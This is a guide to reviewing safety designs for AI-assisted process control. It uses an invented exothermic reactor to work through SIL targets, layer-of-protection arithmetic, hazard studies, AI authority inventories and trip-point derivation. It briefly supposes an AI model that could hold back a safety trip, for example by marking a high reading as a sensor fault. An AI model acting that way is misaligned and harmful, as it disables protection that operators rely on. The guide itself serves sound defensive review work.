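# Safety design reviews for AI-assisted control systems: what to require before approval

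## What is reviewed, and the terms the review uses

A safety design review is a formal examination of a design against stated requirements, held before the system goes into service. It ends in approval, conditional approval or refusal. Engineers hold such reviews for chemical plants, machinery, railways and aircraft. Some of the designs they now review include AI-assisted control, in which a learned model advises on a physical process, changes the process's targets or commands its equipment. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data.

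### The parts of a controlled process

The example from here on is an invented chemical reactor, a stirred vessel in which a liquid feed reacts and gives off heat (an exothermic reaction). Cooling water carries the heat away, and the reactor normally runs at 80 °C. Runaway begins at 120 °C, as hotter contents react faster and release more heat until the cooling cannot keep up. If the cooling fails, the temperature rises by up to 6 °C a minute, so the reactor can go from 80 °C to runaway in as little as 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

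During normal operation, a simple control loop holds the temperature steady. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the target value of 80 °C, and calculates a correction. An actuator, in this case a valve on the cooling-water line, makes the correction. When the sensor reads 82 °C, the controller opens the valve a little further, the temperature falls, and the loop repeats. This doesn't require AI. Most industrial loops use PID control, a formula based on a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

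Alarms, trips and interlocks form further layers around the loop. *Control systems*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes them, though the page is old and lists parts of the main international standard as drafts. An alarm alerts a person that something is wrong, and its value depends on how the person responds. HSE puts the chance that an operator fails to act correctly at about one in ten in a well-designed system, and one in a hundred at best. A trip takes the process to a safe condition without human action when a measurement passes a fixed value. An interlock blocks dangerous commands, such as opening the feed while the stirrer is off.

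Trips and interlocks form the protection system, and HSE wants it sufficiently independent of the controller. Suppose the reactor's only temperature sensor sticks at 80 °C. The controller has no error to correct, and a trip that reads the same sensor never fires. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats two protections counted as separate. The trip therefore needs its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve.

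### Where AI enters

AI can advise an operator. Evonik, a German chemicals group, uses its COMPAS system at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models on the results. Within seconds, the models recommend an efficient operating mode on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. In the first applications, specific steam consumption fell by about six percent.

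In such a plant, a person decides whether to act on the model's recommendations, which helps only if that person would notice a bad one. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill of running the plant by hand.

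AI can also change the setpoint, which the ordinary control loop then follows. An article in the refining trade magazine PTQ (*Catalysis 2026 Issue*, 2026) describes software agents that learn by trial and error on a model of the plant, then issue new setpoints every few minutes in operation with no operator involved. The invented reactor works this way. Its AI may move the temperature setpoint anywhere between 75 and 85 °C, perhaps to raise output or save cooling water. A higher setpoint leaves less time to respond in an emergency. From 85 °C, the worst-case rise reaches 120 °C in 5 minutes and 50 seconds, 50 seconds sooner than from 80 °C.

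AI can also command the equipment directly. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes an ingredient of synthetic rubber, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers could not do it. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company and Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, gave the task to a learned model. They first trained it on a simulator. Then, for six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The model began controlling the valves directly only after that. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has now been in routine use for more than four years. Fixed rules limit its output, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can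 switch it off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production staff recalls operators phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

CISA urges caution with this kind of active system, since a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. A single AI product can have more than one level of authority, from giving advice to changing setpoints to issuing direct commands. The ENEOS model was first used for advice and later controlled the process. Honeywell's Experion Cognition platform, which had a live demonstration at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, makes both recommendations and automated decisions, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). So reviewers have to approve a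 particular connection between a model and a process, with a stated degree of authority, rather than a product by name.

All of these arrangements leave the protection system unchanged. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expect AI to be used inside a safety trip only in rare cases. They note that existing functional safety standards do not cover the extra development steps this would need, from data preparation to monitoring for drift.

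### Functional safety and its measures

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard from which the process, machinery and nuclear industries derive their own. IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to the signals it receives. This includes the reactor's trip but not the thickness of the vessel wall. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, puts inherent safety through design ahead of functional safety. For example, a vessel that holds too little material for a runaway reaction needs no trip to guard against one.

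A safety function is an action that the plant relies on to reduce a stated risk. Its specification must state what the function does and how reliably it must do it. In the IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must cut the risk of rupture by a factor of 150. For the reactor, one safety function would close the feed valve and start emergency cooling when the temperature reaches a fixed high limit.

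A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act. The function's safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade based on how likely the function is to fail on a demand.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
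| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The two columns are reciprocals. A factor of 150 means a failure on one demand in 150, or about 0.0067, which falls in SIL 2. The ranges apply to functions that act no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. The SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve, so a supplier's "SIL 2" label on a logic unit is by itself weak evidence that the function meets SIL 2. HSE notes that actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip.

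An AI system can make these odds worse without affecting the protection. HSE doesn't let anyone claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or roughly one in eleven years, for an ordinary control system. Suppose control faults push the reactor to its trip once in ten years, and the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the temperature goes past the trip unchecked about once in a thousand years. If poor control by an AI system raises the demands to one a year, this happens about once in a hundred years, even though the trip is unchanged. HSE therefore wants designers to account for the failures of any control system that can raise the demand rate, even one that isn't classed as safety-related.

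A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent or contained. For a metal press, that usually means standstill. In the reactor's safe state, the feed is shut but the stirrer and cooling keep running, because the material already in the vessel goes on reacting and its heat passes poorly to the cooling water without stirring. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting power or isolating a line, from active ones, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows the reaction. Active ones fail if their power or water supply fails, so whatever supplies the reactor's stirrer and cooling is also part of the protection.

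### What the review decides

The nearest established procedure is the functional safety assessment. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), published by The 61508 Association, a British industry group, quotes the standard's definition of this as an investigation, based on evidence, to judge the functional safety that a system has achieved. The assessors then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

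Assessors get part of their evidence from testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines testing as determining characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A test can show that the reactor's trip acts at its set temperature, but the assessors judge whether that temperature is right. A trip specified at 119 °C could pass every test and still leave only ten seconds before runaway. The 61508 Association likewise says that validation shows that the finished system meets its requirements, while assessors also consider whether the requirements are complete, consistent and sufficient.

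IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44 percent of the primary causes lay in the specification. Another 21 percent lay in design, implementation, installation and commissioning, so about two thirds of the primary causes were present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small, and the study dates from the 1990s, before learned models were used to control valves. Still, testing a system against its specification cannot find faults in the specification itself, which were the largest group in this study.

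Certification is a statement by an independent third party that an object fulfils specified requirements. According to the ISO/IEC definition reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, such a statement does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee. A temperature controller's certificate covers the requirements written for that controller, but cannot cover its use in this reactor, where this AI moves the setpoint and less than six minutes are available. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that evidence of compliance is always necessary, but that formal certification is required only in some sectors and jurisdictions.

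A functional safety audit examines whether people follow the procedures and whether the procedures suit their purpose. An auditor who visits the reactor a year after approval might compare the log of trip overrides with the rule on who may authorise them. According to the 61508 Association, auditors do not judge whether the system has achieved functional safety, but the assessors who do almost always use audit records.

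### A one-page checklist

Samizo-AITL's undated *AI Control Safety Design Checklist*, written by a control engineer, reduces the approval decision for AI-assisted control to a single page. It lists three elements, and a design must have all three before it goes into service.

The first element is a safety envelope, the set of limits the system must stay within whatever the AI proposes. The designer lists the variables to watch, then sets upper and lower bounds, limits on how fast each may change, and limits on how long the system may stay in a given state. People must define these values as fixed constants that no learning process may alter. For the reactor, the envelope has to limit the vessel's actual temperature. The range of 75 to 85 °C limits only the setpoint the AI may request. If the cooling water is lost, the vessel heats towards 120 °C even though the setpoint is at a permitted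 80 °C.

The stop function, which the checklist calls "stop logic", acts when a measured quantity exceeds a threshold. The logic must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result, and it must keep a full log. The sample command, "ADAPT_STOP", suggests halting an adaptive controller, which on the reactor would remove the AI from control without reducing the heat.

The last element is a recovery sequence, the ordered steps back to normal operation. Under the checklist, a stopped system must pass through all four modes in this order: safe, diagnostic, limited and normal. AI may not decide when the system moves from one mode to the next. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may analyse causes and summarise logs but may not judge safety, order a stop or approve a restart. CISA and its partners similarly say that these models "almost certainly should not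 be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

This is one practicing engineer's proposal. It includes no test results or reliability targets, and its sample variables (position, velocity, voltage, current) come from controlling motors and moving machines. The engineer also sells design reviews, at a guide price of 50,000 to 100,000 yen for one or two hours. Each of the three elements therefore needs checking against the standards and against what has happened in real plants.

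*AI Control Risk Review*, a companion page from Samizo-AITL, centers on whether the AI ever holds real authority over the physical system. Its diagram allows the AI only to advise a layer of fixed supervisory logic, which passes instructions to the ordinary controller. The invented reactor could fit that diagram if fixed logic checked every setpoint before the controller received it. The column at Yokkaichi conflicts with the diagram because a learned model has set the valves there for more than four years.

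## How much authority the AI has, and how strict the review must be

The reviewer's first task is to list what the AI can read, write to and switch off. A supplier's diagram may show a model that only gives advice, while the model's login can write to every setpoint in the plant. The list has to record the AI's actual permissions, since a software fault or an intruder could use any of them.

### The authority inventory

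For the invented reactor, a first version fits in a small table.

| Access | What the reactor's AI has | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Vessel temperature, cooling-water temperature and flow, feed rate, position of the cooling valve | Whether the trip depends on any of the same sensors |
| Write | Temperature setpoint, from 75 to 85 °C | Whether fixed logic outside the AI enforces the range |
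| Switch off | Nothing | Whether the AI's login could silence an alarm, override the trip or change the controller's mode |

CISA and its partner agencies ask plant owners to inventory all AI components and the components that rely on them, and to log the inputs and outputs of both. They also ask owners to give the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from that of any person or ordinary machine. After an incident at the reactor, an investigator could then tell whether the AI or an operator raised the setpoint.

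Some entries on the list will come from equipment that wasn't bought as AI. Suppliers now build models into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to demand details in the contract, including where the supplier hosts the models and when the operator can disable them. The supplier's remote update route also belongs on the list, because anyone who can update a model in effect has its authority.

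Even read access can be a risk if it opens a way into the plant. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without a standing inward connection. An AI that only advises can use such a design, but the reactor's AI has to send setpoints back into the network. The reviewer should treat that return path as part of the control system.

The inventory should also record who can switch off the AI and what happens next. CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. In the reactor, the ordinary controller keeps running when the AI stops, but it holds the last setpoint it received. If that was 85 °C, the reactor stays at 85 °C until a person or a fixed rule changes the setpoint.

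### From authority to hazards

For each item the AI can write, the design team now asks what could happen if the output is wrong, late or missing. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply a fixed list of guidewords to one function at a time. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), gives a typical list: none, too much, too little, too early, too late, as well as, part of, opposite, and other than. For the reactor's setpoint, "none" means the AI has stopped sending values, and "opposite" means it raises the setpoint when it should lower it.

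One row of the study, turned on its side to fit the page, might read as follows.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Temperature setpoint |
| Guideword | Too late |
| Deviation | The setpoint stays at 85 °C after the cooling water has warmed up on a hot afternoon |
| Possible causes | The training data contained no water this warm; the water-temperature sensor has drifted; the link to the AI has failed and the controller is holding the last value |
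| Consequence | The cooling valve is almost fully open, so a small increase in feed pushes the temperature up and the trip has to act. If the trip fails, the reactor can run away |
| Existing protection | High-temperature alarm, trip, and a relief device that vents the vessel before it bursts |
| Action | Add fixed logic that cuts the feed if the cooling valve stays more than 90 percent open for two minutes |

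The setpoint limit has no effect here because 85 °C is a permitted value. Lowering the setpoint now wouldn't help much either, since the valve can add almost no more cooling. The action therefore cuts the feed, which is the source of the heat. The row still lacks a frequency because, although engineers can look up how often a pump fails, nobody has years of records for this model on this reactor.

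IET suggests adding a data scientist to the team, who may recognise failures that plant engineers haven't seen before. For example, a model may give too much weight to conditions that were common in its training data, or perform badly when its inputs are noisy. IET also distinguishes three groups of inputs: those a model should receive in normal operation, those it may receive when something else has failed, and those an attacker might supply. A reading from a temperature sensor stuck at 80 °C belongs to the second group. A supplier's accuracy figures may cover only normal operation, so the reviewer should ask specifically about the other two groups.

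A HAZOP team tends to examine one deviation at a time. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which IET also recommends considering, starts from a map of who controls what. For each command on the map, the team asks whether harm could follow if the command is not given, is given, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong length of time. This can expose hazards in which no component has failed. For example, an operator might throttle the cooling water to clean a filter, and a minute later the AI might raise the setpoint to increase output. Either action alone would be harmless. The hazard analysis should include combinations like this, whichever method the team uses.

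### Usage levels and technology classes

In January 2024, ISO and IEC proposed a way to grade AI in and around safety systems in their technical report TR 5469. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The scheme gives each AI component a usage level based on its role, and a technology class based on how far engineers can check it with known methods. The reactor examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

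| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to close the feed valve in an emergency |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model inside the trip warns maintenance staff that a sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, where the resulting function can make automatic decisions | A model writes the trip's logic |
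| B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, with no automatic decisions possible | A model suggests test cases to the trip's engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model changes the temperature setpoint |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A model forecasts next month's steam use from a one-way copy of plant data |

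The reactor's AI is at level C because it can change how often the trip has to act, though it has no part in the trip itself. TR 5469's example of this level is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate. A version that only advised operators would probably also be at level C, because bad advice could cause a trip if operators followed it. The usage level therefore doesn't show how much authority the AI has, so the reviewer should record both the level and the authority inventory.

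Technology is class I if engineers can develop and review it under the existing functional safety standards. It is class II if those standards are not sufficient but engineers can identify extra methods to make up for what they lack, and class III if engineers cannot identify such methods. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries beneath a neural network can be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

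The level and class together determine what the reviewer can accept. At levels A1 to C, class II technology must meet an additional set of requirements. For class III, according to TR 5469, no known set of requirements would reduce the risk enough. These rules apply even to the reactor's AI, which performs no safety function. Its supplier must argue that it belongs in class II, stating which extra methods the supplier used and what they demonstrated. That seems feasible for a model with a few inputs and one output that can move by ten degrees. TR 5469 also allows AI at levels A1 to C to learn only during development, so the reactor's AI may not keep learning while it runs.

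At level D, existing risk-reduction methods are enough for all three classes, and the AI may learn in service. Because this gives suppliers a good reason to claim level D, reviewers have good reason to check the claim. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) claims level D for a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. An independent emergency shutdown acts when the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, whatever the forecast. The separation looks sound. But the forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid the shutdown, so if it works, it lowers the demand rate on the shutdown, which is TR 5469's example of level C. Operators could also wait too long because of an overly optimistic forecast.

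For the reactor to reach level D, its supplier would have to show that no sequence of setpoints between 75 and 85 °C could make a demand on the trip more likely. The supplier can't show this, because the hot afternoon in the HAZOP row is a counterexample.

TR 5469 presents all this as an example of a classification scheme. It is guidance, and nobody can certify a system against it.

### A successor still in draft

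The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to the project page for part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, these will cover AI inside safety functions, AI used to develop them, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The reactor falls into the third category. BSI, the British standards body, reports that specialists from the AI and functional safety committees are writing the series together.

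In 2024, IET gave 2026 as the standard's planned publication date. Part 3, which contains application examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026. Its comment period closed on 11 April, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Flehmig and colleagues also describe the standard as under development.

The classes also appear in the draft third edition of IEC 61508 part 1, which BSI has put out for comment. Under this draft, the standard applies to class I software without additions, and to class II software together with the extra requirements in TS 22440. IEC registered part 2 of the new edition for formal approval on 29 May 2026, according to its record for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Until these texts are final, a reviewer can use the levels and classes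 to organise questions, but a supplier's claim of conformity with TS 22440 refers to a draft that can still change.

### The US military's categories

The US Department of Defense grades software by how much control it has over hazards, using a scheme from the safety standard MIL-STD-882E. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) describes the scheme. Category 1 is autonomous software, category 2 is semi-autonomous, category 3 is "redundant fault tolerant" and category 4 is influential. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the hazard to get an index from 1 to 4. Software at index 1 needs the most analysis and testing.

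If a failure could be catastrophic, software in category 1 or 2 gets index 1. Index 1 requires analysis of the code itself, including tests of how each condition in the program affects its decisions. Nagy and colleagues argue that this analysis would probably be impossible for a machine-learning function. Until better methods exist, they consider reducing the software's safety significance the most effective remedy. For a catastrophic hazard, this means moving the software to category 3, where it gets index 2 and the code analysis is no longer compulsory.

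The two schemes lead to similar advice but treat severity differently. TR 5469's usage levels don't depend on severity, so an AI that sets the temperature of a warm-water tank could be at level C, the same as the reactor's AI. The military index includes severity from the start. On the reactor, where a burst vessel could kill people, a claim to category 3 would be convincing only if independent protection covered every hazard the AI could cause. An operator who clicks "accept" on each setpoint without checking it does little to reduce the AI's authority, so adding that step doesn't justify a lower category.

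### How reliable the stop function must be

None of these grades quantifies the protection. Process engineers usually do that with a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply the frequency of dangerous events by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. The result must not exceed the frequency the company will tolerate.

Suppose that the reactor without AI produces 0.1 dangerous demands a year, or one every ten years. The relief device fails one time in 100. The company will tolerate a burst vessel at a frequency of no more than 5 in a million a year. The highest acceptable probability that the stop function fails on a demand is then

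target frequency ÷ (demands per year × probability that the relief device fails).

The AI changes only the demand rate in this calculation. If it raises the rate to one demand a year, the stop function has to be ten times more reliable.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous demands per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability that the relief device fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Demands per year that the relief device would not contain | 0.001 | 0.01 |
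| Target frequency per year | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Highest acceptable failure probability of the stop function | 0.005 (5 in 1,000) | 0.0005 (5 in 10,000) |
| Grade | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

If the company installed the AI and kept the old stop function, the vessel would burst 1 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 times a year, or 5 times per 100,000 years. That is ten times the target. One demand a year is also at the upper edge of the range where the SIL table applies.

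With these figures, the requirement moves from SIL 2 to SIL 3 once demands exceed 0.5 a year. If the AI only doubles the demands to 0.2 a year, the acceptable failure probability falls to 0.0025. The requirement is still SIL 2, but a stop function that fails 5 times in 1,000 demands is no longer good enough. So the review needs the calculated failure probability as well as the SIL.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and the authority inventory helps reviewers check whether they do. Suppose the AI could also raise the feed rate. A single bad output might then start a runaway and put more material in the vessel than the relief device can vent. In such a runaway, the relief device would fail far more often than one time in 100.

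A company facing a SIL 3 requirement can either upgrade the stop function or restrict the AI until demands on that function are rare enough. An upgrade may mean more sensors and valves and more frequent testing. Narrowing the setpoint range to 75 to 82 °C, or adding the logic that cuts the feed, may well be cheaper. Either way, someone has to justify the demand rate, and the section on tests explains how testing can help do so.

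### Credit for ordinary control

The same arithmetic can understate the requirement. If the AI steadied the reactor and halved the demands to 0.05 a year, the stop function would be allowed to fail on 1 demand in 100, which is SIL 1. But HSE doesn't accept a claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. If the demands come from control failures, a designer can't claim 0.05 a year, however smoothly the AI has run so far.

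IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, sets the same ceiling in its 2016 edition. It also lets designers credit a function in the ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, unless the company builds and manages it as a safety system. Designers may count up to two such functions as protection, or only one if the control system itself caused the demand. Each function they count must be independent of the cause and of the other layers of protection. IEC reissued the complete series as a set, *Functional safety* (2026), in June 2026, so the reviewer should note which edition the plant follows.

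Suppose the reactor's control system shuts off the feed at 95 °C, well before the trip acts. With the AI raising demands to one a year, a designer could credit this shut-off with reducing the risk tenfold. The acceptable failure probability of the stop function would then return to 0.005, or SIL 2. This credit is legitimate if the shut-off still works when the AI, or the equipment it runs on, has failed, but not if the shut-off reads the same sensor whose fault caused the AI's error.

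The designer might then add the high-temperature alarm as another factor of ten, since HSE gives a well-designed alarm response about a one-in-ten chance of failure. The result is then 0.05, or SIL 1, two grades below the original SIL 3. This breaks the limit if the alarm runs in the same control system as the AI and the shut-off, because the designer has counted two functions of the system whose fault caused the demand. Another objection is that, in the worst case, an operator has less than six minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act.

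The analysis gives no separate credit for the AI's own good behaviour, because it covers the occasions when that behaviour fails. This applies even if a supplier says that the model has learned to avoid high temperatures.

### The dispute over AI in safety functions

So far the AI has stayed outside the stop function, and people disagree about whether it should ever be part of it. In guidance from December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC) and seven other agencies all but rule out large language models for safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false data. The agencies add that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

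The agencies are less strict about control than about safety decisions. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because some models respond too slowly. They also want thresholds at which the plant goes back to a non-AI system. The guidance is voluntary and stops short of a ban, so a plant like the one at Yokkaichi doesn't contradict it outright. An operator could approve each new setpoint on the reactor, where a delay of a few minutes does little harm, but an emergency stop can't wait for approval.

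The opposing case is that AI can notice dangers that existing equipment misses. IET accepts that AI may detect serious threats that nobody could detect before, and may decide more consistently than people where people often err. In the hydrogen system, for example, ordinary sensors give only the present concentration, and a conventional simulation of a leak takes hours. The models that Flehmig and colleagues trained produce a forecast within seconds, with an estimate of its uncertainty. The average error in predicted concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. The experiments used a rectangular channel, though, and the team has not yet shown that the results carry over to the compartment of a real ship.

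Proponents of AI in control systems attach conditions to its use. The IET accepts it most readily where a wrong decision has minor consequences, as with a machine behind a guard, or where other protection keeps the system safe enough. In many cases it expects a layer of fixed rules around the AI, and it wants a mechanism that keeps the output within safe bounds. It doubts that AI could be trusted enough to replace conventional safety systems. Flehmig and colleagues check the incoming data, monitor the models for unfamiliar inputs and let the operator override the output. They leave the emergency shutdown to conventional logic.

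On a process like the reactor, the two sides would approve much the same design. They disagree more where no conventional layer can provide the protection. Flehmig and colleagues note that a conventional safety controller may be unable to handle camera images reliably. If a machine's safety depends on recognising a person in such an image, a learned model may have to perform the safety function itself, at level A1. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems. EU law has specific rules for learned safety components (see the section on laws).

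For most plants, how strict the review must be depends on whether the safety case relies on the AI. Suppose the reactor's owner adds a thermal camera and a model that looks for hot patches on the vessel wall. The model can request a stop, but the trip still acts on its own sensor. If the model misses a hot patch, the trip protects the reactor as well as it did before. TR 5469 puts such a model at level C, because it reduces a risk that is already acceptable without it. If the owner then counts the model as a tenfold risk reduction in the layer calculation, and relies on that factor to meet the target, the model becomes a safety function and the review must treat it as level A1.

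Extra stops can add risk even when the model can only trigger a stop. IET warns that demands caused by AI can put a system into an abnormal recovery state, in which harm is more likely. The reviewer should therefore ask how many false stops a year the camera will cause. The model should also be unable to hold back the trip, for instance by marking a high reading as a sensor fault, because a wrong output could then disable the protection.

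## Checking the limits the AI must never cross

The reactor's protection depends on a few limits, such as the temperature at which the trip activates and the range of setpoints the AI can choose from. The safety envelope lists them. A reviewer checks whether the list is complete, where each limit came from, and what enforces it if the AI issues a command that would violate it.

### What the envelope contains

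Samizo-AITL's checklist includes bounds, rate limits and time limits for each variable, and a reviewer should add the operating mode in which each limit applies. The US workplace safety rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, similarly requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. Employers must also write procedures for each phase of operation, from first start-up to restart after an emergency shutdown.

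For the invented reactor, the envelope might look like this.

| Variable | Limit | Mode | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel temperature, upper | Trip at 100 °C | All | Derived below |
| Vessel temperature, lower | Feed shuts below 70 °C | Production | In a cold vessel the feed reacts too slowly, builds up and releases its heat later |
| Rise in vessel temperature | 2 °C a minute, for no longer than 30 seconds | Production | Faster than any planned change, slower than the rise after a total loss of cooling |
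| Rise in vessel temperature | 3 °C a minute | Start-up, with the feed shut | Normal rate of warming an empty or unreacting vessel |
| Cooling valve | More than 90 percent open for no longer than two minutes | Whenever the feed is open | The hazard study found too little cooling in reserve |
| AI's setpoint | 75 to 85 °C, changing by at most 0.5 °C a minute | Production only | The range that the hazard study covered |

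The limit on the rate of rise gives an early warning. If all cooling fails at 80 °C, the vessel warms by 6 °C a minute and breaks this limit after 30 seconds, at 83 °C. It reaches the trip point only after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. But a rise of 1 °C a minute would never break the rate limit, and a noisy sensor could break it when nothing is wrong, so the reactor needs the temperature limit too.

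Limits that depend on the mode add the risk that the system is in the wrong mode. If someone leaves the control system in start-up mode after opening the feed, the looser start-up limit still applies when the stricter one should. The reviewer should ask who or what can change the mode, and whether the logic checks that the feed valve is shut before it accepts "start-up".

The time allowed outside a limit depends on how the damage happens. Refineries use the API 584 standard to set limits that protect pipes and vessels from corrosion and similar damage. According to Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020), damage typically takes hours to days past a "critical" limit and weeks to months past a "standard" one. In the reactor, a runaway takes minutes. One variable may therefore need several limits. A reviewer who finds "high temperature: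 90 °C" with no time attached can't tell which kind of damage the limit is meant to prevent.

Each limit also needs an action to take when it is crossed. In November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. A vent valve had failed shut, and temperature and pressure rose past the plant's own safe operating limits. The written procedure called for evacuation once those limits were passed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) reports that the company had set no alarms on the limits and had not trained operators well enough in what they meant, so people stayed inside and tried to find the fault.

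### Deriving the trip temperature

US nuclear regulation separates two numbers that designers of other plants sometimes merge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, a safety limit protects a physical barrier, such as the cladding around nuclear fuel. A separate setting triggers the automatic protection, and the operator must choose it so that the protection corrects the problem before the plant exceeds the safety limit. Applicants must also submit a summary of the reasons for both.

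The reactor's safety limit is 120 °C. The trip has to act below that temperature because the vessel keeps heating while the equipment responds and for some time after the feed stops.

| Step | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Runaway begins | 120 °C |
| Rise during a 60-second response, at 6 °C a minute | −6 °C |
| Overshoot after the feed is cut, as material in the vessel goes on reacting | −8 °C |
| Sensor may read low | −1 °C |
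| Latest trip point | 105 °C |
| Trip point in the design | 100 °C |

The reviewer can check this by working forwards. When the sensor reads 100 °C, the vessel is really at 101 °C. It reaches 107 °C by the time the feed valve has closed, and peaks at 115 °C. The remaining 5 °C would allow another 50 seconds of response time, on top of the 60 seconds that the next section breaks down.

Each limit needs its own evidence, starting with the 120 °C limit. Chemists usually find such a figure by heating a sample in a closed, insulated container and recording when it begins to heat itself. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Givaudan Second Investigation Update* (2025) describes tests of this kind that investigators ran on the plant's ingredients after the Louisville explosion. The plant's managers had not known that the sugar ingredient could decompose so violently. They had fitted a relief device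 a quarter of the size needed.

T2 Laboratories in Florida made a similar mistake. Its reactor exploded in 2007 after the cooling failed during the 175th batch of a fuel additive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* reports that a second, unwanted reaction began above 390 °F (199 °C), slightly above the normal production temperature. The company had not recognised the hazard. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* derives a safe range that ends at 100 °C, leaving a 100 °C margin. T2 regularly ran at about 190 °C. The invented reactor normally runs only 40 °C below runaway, so it depends heavily on its trip, and a ten-degree error in the 120 °C figure would exceed the whole reserve.

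The allowance for sensor error depends on how long the sensor goes between calibrations. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) discusses a sensor that is calibrated every 24 months and whose maker allows for a drift of 0.25 percent of its measuring range every six months. For a sensor with a range of 200 °C, that is 0.5 °C every six months. If the drift always goes the same way, it adds up to 2 °C over 24 months. If the drift in each six-month period is random and independent, engineers take the square root of the sum of the four squared drifts, which gives 1 °C. The reactor's allowance of 1 °C is therefore enough for two years only if the drift is random and independent, and even then drift uses all of it.

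Under the standard the Commission endorses, the allowance should cover 95 percent of errors, with 95 percent confidence. According to ISA (2000), the automation engineers' society, the industry first wrote the standard in the mid-1970s because US nuclear plants had filed many incident reports that traced back to neglected drift. Nuclear plants later found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with their own engineering calculations. So a reviewer should read the trip value from the installed equipment and compare it with the derivation.

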